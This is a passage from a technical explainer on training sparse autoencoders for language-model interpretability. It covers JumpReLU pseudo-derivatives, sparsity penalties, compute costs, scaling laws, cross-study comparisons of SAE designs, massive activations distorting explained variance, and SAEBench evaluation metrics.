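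Real latents have false positives. Without them, all latents would have the same threshold and one global value would be enough. Suppose a latent's feature is present on only a share $q$ of the tokens where its pre-activation is at the threshold. Switching the latent on reduces the error by $\theta^2$ on those tokens and increases it by $\theta^2$ on the others, for an average reduction of $(2q - 1)\theta^2$. With $q$ at 60% and $\lambda$ at 0.01, the threshold has to reach 0.22 before this reduction offsets the sparsity penalty. If $q$ is below a half, the threshold rises even without a penalty. Latents with noisier pre-activations should therefore end up with higher thresholds.

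### The straight-through estimator

Training cannot compute the expected loss over all possible text, so it has to estimate the gradient from a batch of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its output with the real step function, but when the code works backwards to find the gradient, it replaces the step's useless derivative with an artificial one called a pseudo-derivative. They define two, one for the activation function and one for the step function that counts active latents:

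$$\frac{\tilde\partial}{\tilde\partial\theta}\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$$\frac{\tilde\partial}{\tilde\partial\theta}\,H(z-\theta) = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The tildes mark these as substitutes for real derivatives. $K$ is a rectangle function, equal to 1 when its input is between −½ and ½ and 0 otherwise. The bandwidth $\varepsilon$ is the width of a window centred on the threshold. A token affects a latent's threshold only if the latent's pre-activation falls inside this window.

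With a threshold of 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.1, the window runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Raising the threshold past a pre-activation near 0.5 lowers the latent's output by about 0.5. Spreading this drop over a window 0.1 wide gives a slope of −5, which is the first pseudo-derivative. The count of active latents drops by 1 over the same width, so its slope is −10.

The chain rule combines the two, so each token in the window contributes $(2\theta\, d \cdot e - \lambda)/\varepsilon$ to the threshold's gradient. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.01$, this averages 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. If 1% of the batch falls in the window, the average over the whole batch is 0.002. The exact formula gives the same result, since the density is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 and 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The estimate also reproduces the half contribution approximately, because the error $e$ includes all of the latent's contribution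 on tokens just above the threshold and none on tokens just below.

This is kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a density by counting the samples near a point. A narrow window contains few tokens and gives a noisy estimate, while a wide one includes tokens too far from the threshold to be affected by a small change in it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a range of bandwidths and chose 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors to a mean squared length of one. The window's shape mattered little, with triangular and Gaussian windows giving much the same reconstruction at each L0 on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, a base model.

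Two details in their code keep the method stable. Training adjusts the logarithm of each threshold, so the threshold can never become negative. The code also applies a ReLU to the pre-activations before the JumpReLU. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but stops negative pre-activations from affecting the gradient when a threshold is so small that its window extends below zero.

### What separate thresholds add

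The two tokens from the previous section had these pre-activations for latents 1 to 5:

- Token A: 5.0, 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1
- Token B: 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 0.2

With every threshold at 1, two latents are active on token A and four on token B, the same selection that BatchTopK made. Lowering only the fifth latent's threshold to 0.15 activates it on token B, where its pre-activation is 0.2, but not on token A, where its pre-activation is 0.1. The table uses the same simplifying assumptions as before, so the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values.

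| Thresholds | Active on A | Active on B | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Fifth at 0.15, others at 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.26 |
| All at 0.15 | 4 | 5 | 0.01 |
| All at 0.35 | 3 | 4 | 0.14 |

No global threshold can select the same latents as the second row, because any value low enough to keep the 0.2 on token B also keeps the 0.4 and 0.3 on token A.

This selection has a higher error than the last row, which also uses seven latents in total. That is because the example assumes all five latents are accurate, so a larger pre-activation always removes more error. Separate thresholds help when some pre-activations are less reliable than others. If the 0.4 on token A were a false positive, keeping it would add 0.16 to the error instead of removing 0.16. The best selection would then drop the third latent at 0.4 and might well keep the fifth at 0.2.

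*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a forum post on training SAEs, argues that JumpReLU should in theory beat BatchTopK wherever latents need different thresholds. How often this happens in real SAEs is an empirical question, but the gain does not seem large. *SynthSAEBench* describes the two designs as nearly equivalent.

### Training towards a chosen L0

A common complaint about JumpReLU is that researchers cannot set its L0 directly. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, focus on BatchTopK in their synthetic-data experiments because it lets them control L0. The complaint is fair for the plain L0 penalty, since a researcher has to choose $\lambda$, train the SAE, see what L0 it reaches and perhaps start again. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features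 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both use this penalty.

The complaint does not apply to JumpReLU in general, because the same pseudo-derivatives work with other penalties. Rajamanoharan and colleagues already gave one in the original paper:

$$\lambda \left(\frac{\lVert f \rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

This makes the marginal penalty for an active latent depend on the current L0. With $\lambda = 1$ and a target of 50, the marginal penalty is 0.008 when 60 latents are active and zero when 50 are. At 40 it is −0.008, so extra latents reduce the total penalty and training pushes the thresholds down. Since extra latents usually improve the reconstruction, training should settle slightly above the target, where the marginal penalty balances that improvement. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as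 those with the plain penalty.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use a version of this penalty for the SAEs that Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\text{target}}}\left(\lVert f \rVert_0 - L_0^{\text{target}}\right)^2$$

They chose the factor in front so that, at twice the target L0, the penalty's slope would be about the same as the plain penalty's, which is $\lambda$. As printed, the slope there is $4\lambda$, and it equals $\lambda$ when L0 is 25% above the target. Anyone reusing a $\lambda$ from the plain penalty should allow for this.

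Both formulas apply to the count on each token, so they penalise variation between tokens as well as a wrong average. If the target is 50 and one token has 10 active latents while another has 90, the average is right but both tokens incur a penalty. Taken literally, the formulas therefore push the SAE some way towards TopK's fixed count. Averaging the count over the batch before squaring would avoid this.

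Another method keeps the plain form of the loss and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. *SynthSAEBench* uses an automatic controller that changes $\lambda$ until the SAE reaches the desired L0, and trains JumpReLU SAEs this way at L0 values from 15 to 45.

A target L0 is less strict than TopK's $k$. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* trained JumpReLU SAEs with the target penalty and a target of 256, and added random noise to the pre-activations. At the two highest noise levels, the average L0 was 122 and 203, because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30% above the target. TopK and BatchTopK kept their L0 at every noise level. Added noise is an unusual condition, and the Gemma 2 9B results suggest that ordinary training gets close to the target. A researcher should still measure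 the final L0 instead of quoting the target. Google DeepMind's release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, labels its SAEs by L0 range, such as "medium" for 30 to 60.

### Penalising latents that are active too often

With or without a target, the L0 penalty depends only on average L0, which is the sum of all the latents' activation frequencies, and ignores how that sum is distributed. In an SAE with 10,000 latents and an L0 of 50, every latent could be active on 0.5% of tokens, or 50 latents could be active on half of all tokens and the other 9,950 on about 0.25% each. The penalty is the same in both cases, so nothing in the loss discourages a few very frequent latents if they help the reconstruction.

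Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, add a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens in the batch on which latent $i$ is active, a penalty of this kind is

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second part equals it when a latent's frequency $p_i$ equals $p_0$. The penalty now grows with $p_i$ at a rate of $\lambda(1 + 2p_i/p_0)$. With $p_0$ at 10%, this rate is 1.1$\lambda$ for a latent active on 0.5% of tokens, close to the ordinary $\lambda$, and 11$\lambda$ for one active on half of all tokens. The rate replaces $\lambda$ in the gradient formula, so a frequent latent's threshold rises unless the latent removes much more error than a rare one would have to.

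Keeping the linear term in the penalty preserves the lower end of the frequency distribution. Smith and colleagues considered penalising only the squared frequencies, which would avoid the extra constant. But that would barely penalise rare latents and would pull all the frequencies towards the average, leaving few rare latents as well as few frequent ones.

This method needs no new gradient estimator, because a latent's frequency is the average of its step function over a batch, and the step function already has a pseudo-derivative. TopK has no sparsity penalty to modify, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues say it is hard to see how to reduce the number of high-frequency latents in TopK SAEs.

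Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on a chat model, Gemma 2 9B IT, by training SAEs with about 131,000 latents from scratch on instruction data. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the plain penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues use the quadratic penalty around a target L0 as the main term and add a second term that penalizes high-frequency latents. In an aggressive setting, the second term removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They used both penalties for base and chat models, and fine-tuned the chat-model SAEs from the base-model ones.

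### Anthropic's recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a different way to train JumpReLU SAEs. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, keep the activation function and the pseudo-derivative for its threshold but replace the L0 penalty with

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\left(4\, f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right)$$

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. A latent that contributes a vector of length 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum, one of length 0.5 adds 0.96, and one of length 1 adds 0.999. The sum therefore nearly counts the latents with strong activations, and the penalty barely shrinks those activations. The penalty has a substantial slope for weak activations, and Conerly and colleagues let the resulting gradient reach all of the SAE's weights. The encoder can then learn to reduce weak activations, so sparsity doesn't depend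 on the thresholds alone.

The recipe also has two measures against dead latents. One is a small penalty on inactive latents, called the pre-act loss, which grows with the gap between a latent's activation and its threshold. The printed formula measures this gap from $f_i$, which is zero for every inactive latent, although the name suggests that it should use the pre-activation. Either version lowers the threshold, and the pre-activation version also pushes the encoder's output up. The coefficient is only 3 × 10⁻⁶ because the penalty applies to nearly every latent on every token.

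The other measure is to start with far too many active latents. Conerly and colleagues use a sample of data to set each encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents are initially active on each token, then raise $\lambda_S$ from zero to its final value over the whole of training. Llama Scope similarly lowers the number of active latents on a schedule.

The three recipes use these settings:

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Conerly and colleagues | McDougall and colleagues |
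|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | L0 | tanh | Quadratic around a target L0, plus frequency |
| Weights that learn from the penalty | Thresholds | All | Thresholds |
| Typical length of activation vectors | 1 | √d | 1 |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 | 0.001 |
| Initial threshold | 0.001 | About 1.1 | 0.001 |
| Steps over which the coefficient rises | 10,000 | All | 50,000 |

The bandwidths are not directly comparable because the activations are scaled differently. If the vectors have 4,096 entries, Anthropic's scaling gives them an average length of 64. A bandwidth of 2 then corresponds to about 0.03 on the other scale, where the average length is 1. This is still about 30 times wider than 0.001. Many more tokens therefore affect each threshold, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy but more biased.

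In the forum post on Anthropic's method, a practitioner reports that training with the original recipe took around 2 billion tokens, and that L0 hardly fell for roughly the first billion, whatever the coefficient. With Anthropic's recipe, L0 responded to the coefficient and training needed far fewer tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use Anthropic's recipe for their JumpReLU SAEs.

The slow start is probably due in part to training the logarithm of the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, here 7 × 10⁻⁵. Raising a threshold a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, therefore takes about 66,000 steps, or 270 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step, even if every step raises the threshold. In Anthropic's recipe, L0 can also fall through changes to the encoder, without the thresholds having to rise first.

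The two groups disagree about which weights should learn from the penalty. In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the Google DeepMind team reported that adding pseudo-derivatives for the other weights had worked less well than training only the thresholds. That result may not hold for Anthropic's recipe, which also has a different penalty and a much wider window. Conerly and colleagues had not tested their choices one by one, and they asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The practitioner's experience is good evidence that Anthropic's recipe is easier to use, but it does not show which change is responsible.

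### What training costs

Each training step takes less compute with JumpReLU than with TopK. JumpReLU compares each pre-activation with its own threshold, while TopK needs a partial sort on every token to find the $k$ largest of perhaps 131,000 values. TopK also usually needs the AuxK auxiliary loss, which adds about 10% to the compute. In the original comparison on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without any auxiliary loss.

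Avoiding the sort saves less compute than it might seem, because TopK SAEs can also be trained without an exact sort. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained theirs with an approximate method for finding the largest values, which was much faster and gave similar results. The advantage of having no auxiliary loss doesn't apply to Anthropic's recipe, because the pre-act loss is an auxiliary loss.

JumpReLU adds two settings, the bandwidth and the initial threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 for both worked on models from a single layer up to Gemma 2 9B, provided the activations were rescaled to the same scale. Anyone who skips the rescaling would have to tune both again. With the plain L0 penalty, finding the right $\lambda$ also takes extra training runs, which can easily use more compute than JumpReLU saves by not sorting. Using a target L0 avoids most of those runs.

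The number of training tokens probably matters more than any of these. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained every SAE in their comparison on 8 billion tokens, long enough for all of them to converge, so their results are weak evidence about shorter runs. If the original recipe needs a billion tokens before L0 starts to fall, a step that takes less compute cannot make up for that in a short run, and BatchTopK or Anthropic's recipe is the safer choice. For a collection like *Gemma Scope 2*, which uses long training runs and the same settings across many layers, the slow start matters less, and the freedom to add a frequency penalty is a good reason to choose JumpReLU.

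## The trade-off between active latents and reconstruction

An SAE that uses more latents per token can reconstruct activations more accurately, so a low error may only mean that the SAE is less sparse. To compare designs fairly, researchers plot reconstruction error against L0.

### Drawing and reading the curve

Each trade-off curve is for a single language model, layer, dictionary width and SAE design. To draw it, researchers train several SAEs that differ only in sparsity, which they set by varying $k$ for TopK and either $\lambda$ or the target L0 for JumpReLU. They plot each SAE as a point, with average L0 on the horizontal axis and delta loss or FVU on the vertical axis. The curve slopes downwards because error falls as more latents are active.

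When two designs are plotted on the same axes, the vertical gap between their curves at an L0 of 50 shows how much lower the better design's error is when both use 50 active latents. The horizontal gap at a given error shows how many fewer active latents the better design needs to reach that error. If the curves cross, which design is better depends on the L0.

SAEs trained with a penalty rarely have exactly the same L0 as a TopK SAE, so Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between the nearest points to estimate the error of their ReLU SAEs at an L0 of 128.

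SAEs of different widths should be plotted on separate curves. With the same number of active latents, a wider SAE can reconstruct activations more easily, because the choice of which latents are active can carry more information. Choosing 32 latents out of 131,072 can convey about 426 bits, and choosing 32 out of 16.8 million can convey about 650.

### OpenAI's law for width and k

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling, and fitted a formula for the final FVU. With $M$ for the dictionary width, it is

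$$L(M,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_M \ln M + \gamma \ln k \,\ln M} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The fitted constants are $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_M = -0.017$, $\gamma = -0.042$, $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$. The part of the formula that contains $M$ shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The other part depends only on $k$, so it sets a floor that widening the dictionary cannot lower.

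For a width of 131,072, $\ln M$ is 11.78. With $k = 32$, $\ln k$ is 3.47 and the exponent of the width-dependent part is −0.50 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, which gives an error of 0.220. The exponent of the floor is −1.32 − 0.295 = −1.615, which gives 0.199. The same steps for $k = 128$ give the other column:

| | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| Width-dependent error | 0.220 | 0.159 |
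| Floor | 0.199 | 0.177 |
| FVU | 0.419 | 0.336 |
| Explained variance | 58% | 66% |

Using four times as many latents per token therefore removes about a fifth of the error. Under the formula, an SAE with only 32 latents per token would need a dictionary of about 2.4 million latents, 19 times as wide, to reach 0.336. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed on GPT-4 grows roughly as $M^{0.65}$. The wider SAE would need about seven times as many tokens, and each token would take about 19 times as much compute, so training would take over a hundred times the compute.

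Because $\gamma$ is negative, extra width helps more when $k$ is larger. Doubling the width cuts the width-dependent error by 11% at $k = 32$ and by 14% at $k = 128$.

The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of entries in the activation vector. For a vector with 4,096 entries, the formula still predicts an FVU of 0.20 at $k = 4{,}096$ and the same width, although an SAE with that many active latents could reconstruct the vector exactly by giving every dimension its own direction. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with an L0 of 512 already behaved differently from sparser ones, with many latents active on a large share of tokens.

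An SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct everything with one latent per token, so the floor on reconstruction error is not a true limit. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the activation may be unstructured noise. The error from this noise would fall so slowly with width that it would look constant over any range of widths researchers can test in practice.

The constants also depend on the language model. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error at $k = 32$, and their error fell more slowly as the SAEs got wider. Someone working on another model can expect a similar pattern but would need to fit new constants.

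### Head-to-head comparisons

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with the designs that predated JumpReLU SAEs. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU at the same L0 and about the same error as Gated. On GPT-2 small with 131,072 latents, TopK had the best curve for next-token loss of the designs they tried.

Four later comparisons include JumpReLU and at least one member of the TopK family. None of them used a chat model.

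| | Activations | Width | L0 | Training tokens | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, base | 131,000 | About 20 to 150 | 8 billion | JumpReLU equal to or slightly better than TopK |
| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, base | 3,072 to 24,576 | 16 to 64 | 1 billion | BatchTopK better than TopK, mixed against JumpReLU |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, base | 4,000 to 65,000 | 20 to 1,000 | 500 million | BatchTopK, then TopK, then JumpReLU below an L0 of 100 |
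| *SynthSAEBench* | Synthetic | 4,096 | 15 to 45 | 200 million samples | BatchTopK and JumpReLU nearly level |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used delta loss as their main measure and tested three layers of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK at every L0, both on the residual stream and on sublayer outputs. They call JumpReLU a mild improvement over existing methods. They note that their reported results come from only one model, although early runs on the Pythia models gave similar results.

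Bussmann and colleagues measured both FVU and the rise in next-token loss. On GPT-2 small with 12,288 latents, BatchTopK beat TopK and JumpReLU on both measures at $k$ = 16, 32 and 64. On Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, BatchTopK again beat TopK, and it had lower FVU than JumpReLU at every $k$. But it raised next-token loss less than JumpReLU only at $k = 16$, while JumpReLU raised it less at 32 and 64.

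Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for the benchmark SAEBench, all on the same data in the same order. Among SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, the ranking by loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. P-annealing starts from the L1 penalty and gradually moves it closer to a count of active latents. Between an L0 of 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappeared, but p-annealing and ReLU still recovered less loss than the other designs.

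*SynthSAEBench* replaces the language model with a generator of artificial activations. Each activation is a sum of about 34 of 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be present only if a general one is. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly the same explained variance across the whole range of L0, with five training runs at each value.

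### Why the rankings differ

One possible cause is comparing SAEs with different L0s. By OpenAI's law, an SAE with 131,072 latents that ends up at an L0 of 80 instead of 64 has a 3.5% lower error from the extra active latents alone. Bussmann and colleagues criticise the JumpReLU paper for this, because it selected the SAEs closest to each desired L0 and compared them directly, although their actual L0s differed considerably. The criticism is fair for the paper's interpretability ratings, which used SAEs selected this way, but weaker for its trade-off curves, which plot each SAE at its measured L0.

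Differences in training probably matter more. JumpReLU did best against TopK in the study with 8 billion training tokens and worst in the one with 500 million. This fits reports that L0 falls slowly under the original JumpReLU recipe. However, both studies with shorter training used a learning rate about four times as high, which should make the thresholds adjust faster. The models and widths also differed, so the number of tokens is only a likely explanation.

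Using the same settings for every design may still favour one of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues turned off the optimiser's momentum after finding that lower momentum slightly improved JumpReLU's curves, then trained their TopK SAEs the same way.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compares two ways of setting the thresholds in JumpReLU SAEs with 3,072 latents, trained on GPT-2 small. SAEs that learned their thresholds ended at an L0 of 57 and left 16.3% of the variance unexplained. When the training code instead periodically recalculated the thresholds from data, the SAEs ended at an L0 of 65 and left 14.0% unexplained. Both percentages exclude the direction in which the activations vary most, for reasons the next part explains. Judging by how the error of the paper's TopK SAEs changes with $k$, the difference in L0 accounts for only about 0.7 points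 of the 2.3-point gap in unexplained variance. The rest seems to come from how the thresholds were set.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking, as it did for BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, but it cannot explain every difference between studies. Karvonen and colleagues also measured the effect on next-token loss, on the same layer of the same model as Bussmann and colleagues, and BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU up to an L0 of 100. The SAEs in the Karvonen study were wider and were trained on half as many tokens.

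*SynthSAEBench* controls for most of these problems by giving every design the same samples and the same target L0. BatchTopK and JumpReLU nearly tie under these conditions, which suggests that the gap between them is smaller than the effect of ordinary differences in training. The finding that TopK does slightly worse than BatchTopK is better supported, because it appears in two independent studies on language models. ReLU with an L1 penalty is clearly worse than all three.

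### When explained variance hides most of the error

Explained variance can mislead when activations vary much more in one direction than in all the others. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the variance and two SAEs both reconstruct it perfectly. If the first captures 50% of the remaining variance and the second captures 80%, they score 95% and 98%. The scores differ by only three points, but the first SAE misses 2.5 times as much of the variance outside the dominant direction.

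The direction with the most variance is called the first principal component, or PC1. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the total splits into

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{rest}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so its contribution to the FVU is close to zero. The FVU on the remaining components is therefore about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported FVU, or 10 times in the example.

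Real models are more extreme than this example. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten base models. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the vector at a few tokens. Early layers produce them, and attention heads attend to the affected tokens by default. In Qwen-2.5-7B, fewer than 2% of tokens have these very long vectors.

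The table gives results for six of the models, using TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ and four times as many latents as the activation has entries:

| Model | Share of variance in PC1 | Explained variance | Unexplained outside PC1 | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
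| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAEs have the highest explained variance, but they leave a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, about 890 times the reported FVU. Explained variance is not a good predictor of delta loss across models, even when PC1 is removed. The Gemma SAEs have the lowest explained variance and also the lowest delta loss, while Pythia-70M has the smallest error outside PC1 but the second-largest delta loss in the table.

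Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem for some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, because the massive activations occur mainly at that position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance.

Preprocessing matters just as much. Rescaling every activation vector to length one, as Gao and colleagues do, largely removes the problem. When Delisle and Tan tested OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs on rescaled activations, the error outside PC1 was 1.03 times the total FVU, compared with 10.9 times for one of these SAEs on the original activations. An FVU of 0.42 from OpenAI's law is therefore not comparable with an FVU of 0.004 on raw activations.

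Among other public SAEs, the ratio was typically 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. It was about 99 for Qwen Scope, which was trained on data from which extremely long vectors had been removed. When these vectors (about 0.8% of tokens) were also removed from the test data, Qwen Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03.

### When explained variance and delta loss disagree

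Gao and colleagues found that lower squared error consistently meant lower delta loss among SAEs of one design with the same L0 and different widths. This relationship did not hold across designs. At an L0 of 128 on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs had a lower delta loss than SAEs of other designs with the same squared error.

If every SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, a large PC1 does not change how explained variance ranks them, because each SAE's total FVU is its error outside PC1 multiplied by the same constant. But it does make the differences too small to notice. Delisle and Tan show this with a method they call bypass, which removes PC1 from the activations, trains the SAE on the rest and adds PC1 back to the reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass raised explained variance only from 99.96% to 99.98%, but reduced delta loss from 0.115 to 0.065.

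Reconstruction improves because the latents no longer have to reconstruct PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. Bypass stores one extra number per token, the strength of PC1, but cutting $k$ to 63 to compensate preserved 99.4% of the gain in reconstruction outside PC1. In the other models, delta loss fell by between 0.6% and 10.6%.

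The ranking can reverse if an SAE stops reconstructing PC1 well. Whitening rescales the activations so that all directions have similar variance, which gives each direction equal weight in training. On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening cut the error outside PC1 by 39% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. Explained variance would therefore rank the whitened SAE as worse, although that SAE represents most directions better.

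Delta loss is therefore the better measure of whether a model still works with the SAE inserted. Explained variance takes less compute and is fine for comparing SAEs of one design on the same data, ideally reported alongside the error outside PC1.

Massive activations also show a drawback of dropping the L1 penalty. An SAE can reconstruct PC1 with a single latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. For example, two latents at 60 degrees on either side of PC1 can reconstruct a strength of 1 if each has an activation of 1. The L1 penalty is twice as large for this pair as for a single aligned latent. TopK penalizes neither option as long as the latents fit within the $k$ allowed to be active, so different training runs produce different combinations.

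In GPT-2 small, Delisle and Tan ranked each SAE's latents by how much removing them raised the next-token loss. Only 5.5% of the top 50 latents in a TopK SAE had a close match in another training run, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. In a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, all of the top 50 had a match. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

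BatchTopK and JumpReLU had the same problem, at 17.5% and 11.5%. However, these JumpReLU SAEs used thresholds recalculated from data instead of learned under an L0 penalty. An L0 penalty would be larger for two active latents than for one, so the usual training method might do better.

### What SAEBench measures besides the curve

Good reconstruction at a low L0 is useful only if it comes with good latents. To check this, SAEBench scores every SAE on seven other measures:

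| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can detect a known concept, such as positive sentiment |
| Absorption | Whether the latent for a word's first letter fails on some words because other latents have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there |
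| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

The SAEs rank differently on these measures than on the trade-off curve. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which was fifth of seven on the curve at low L0. Its training loss adds up the squared errors of several reconstructions, each using a larger subset of the latents than the one before. Small subsets must therefore reconstruct the activation by themselves, which pushes general features into the smallest subset and makes the full reconstruction somewhat worse.

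On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200 scored best on five measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30% to 40% for absorption and spurious correlation removal. Above an L0 of 200, the advantage often disappeared.

The rankings of other designs also depended on the metric. Gated SAEs scored better than p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption. ReLU SAEs were the worst at reconstruction, but wide ones with an L0 above 200 had the best sparse-probing scores of any design.

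Increasing SAE width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but for most designs it worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal. Matryoshka SAEs were the exception, as their absorption worsened only slightly and their spurious correlation removal generally improved.

The best L0 depended on the metric. Low values often helped interpretability, while high values improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores and reduced feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

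Sparse-probing scores fall within a narrow range, and *SynthSAEBench* reports that SAEBench scores vary substantially between training runs, so small differences between designs are unreliable. On Pythia-160M, reconstruction results were similar to those on Gemma 2 2B, but Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model may not represent concepts like professions well enough for the test to work. The large differences on Gemma 2 2B are still good evidence that the curve alone is a poor guide.

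*SynthSAEBench* tests the same question with features known in advance. It measures how closely each latent's decoder column matches a true feature and how accurately the latent detects when that feature is present. Matryoshka SAEs again scored best on both measures despite poor explained variance. Their detection F1 peaked at about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so even the best SAE was well below the detection accuracy possible from the activations.

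The opposite case was the matching pursuit SAE, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best explained variance of the five designs tested, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When the benchmark packed the same 16,384 features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the matching pursuit SAE's explained variance rose but its latents matched the true features even less well, because it was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. A better curve can also come with worse features when only L0 changes, as the section on choosing L0 explains.

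## Training on chat-model activations

The trade-off curves in the previous section describe base models processing ordinary text. A chat model processes conversations, which contain template tokens marking the turns and text the model itself wrote, and which may run to many turns. These differences can change an SAE's L0 and explained variance even if its design stays the same. To obtain an SAE for a chat model, researchers reuse a base-model SAE, fine-tune one on chat-model activations, or train a new one from scratch.

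### What a conversation does to L0 and explained variance

Some template tokens can cause trouble because their activation vectors are very long. *Gemma Scope* reports this for the tokens that open the user's turn in Gemma's template, which are the same in every conversation. Long vectors also occur without a template. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports extreme lengths on ordinary text for 0.22% of tokens in Mistral-7B Instruct, nearly all of them beginning-of-text tokens or newlines, and for 0.17% in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, all near the start of the text.

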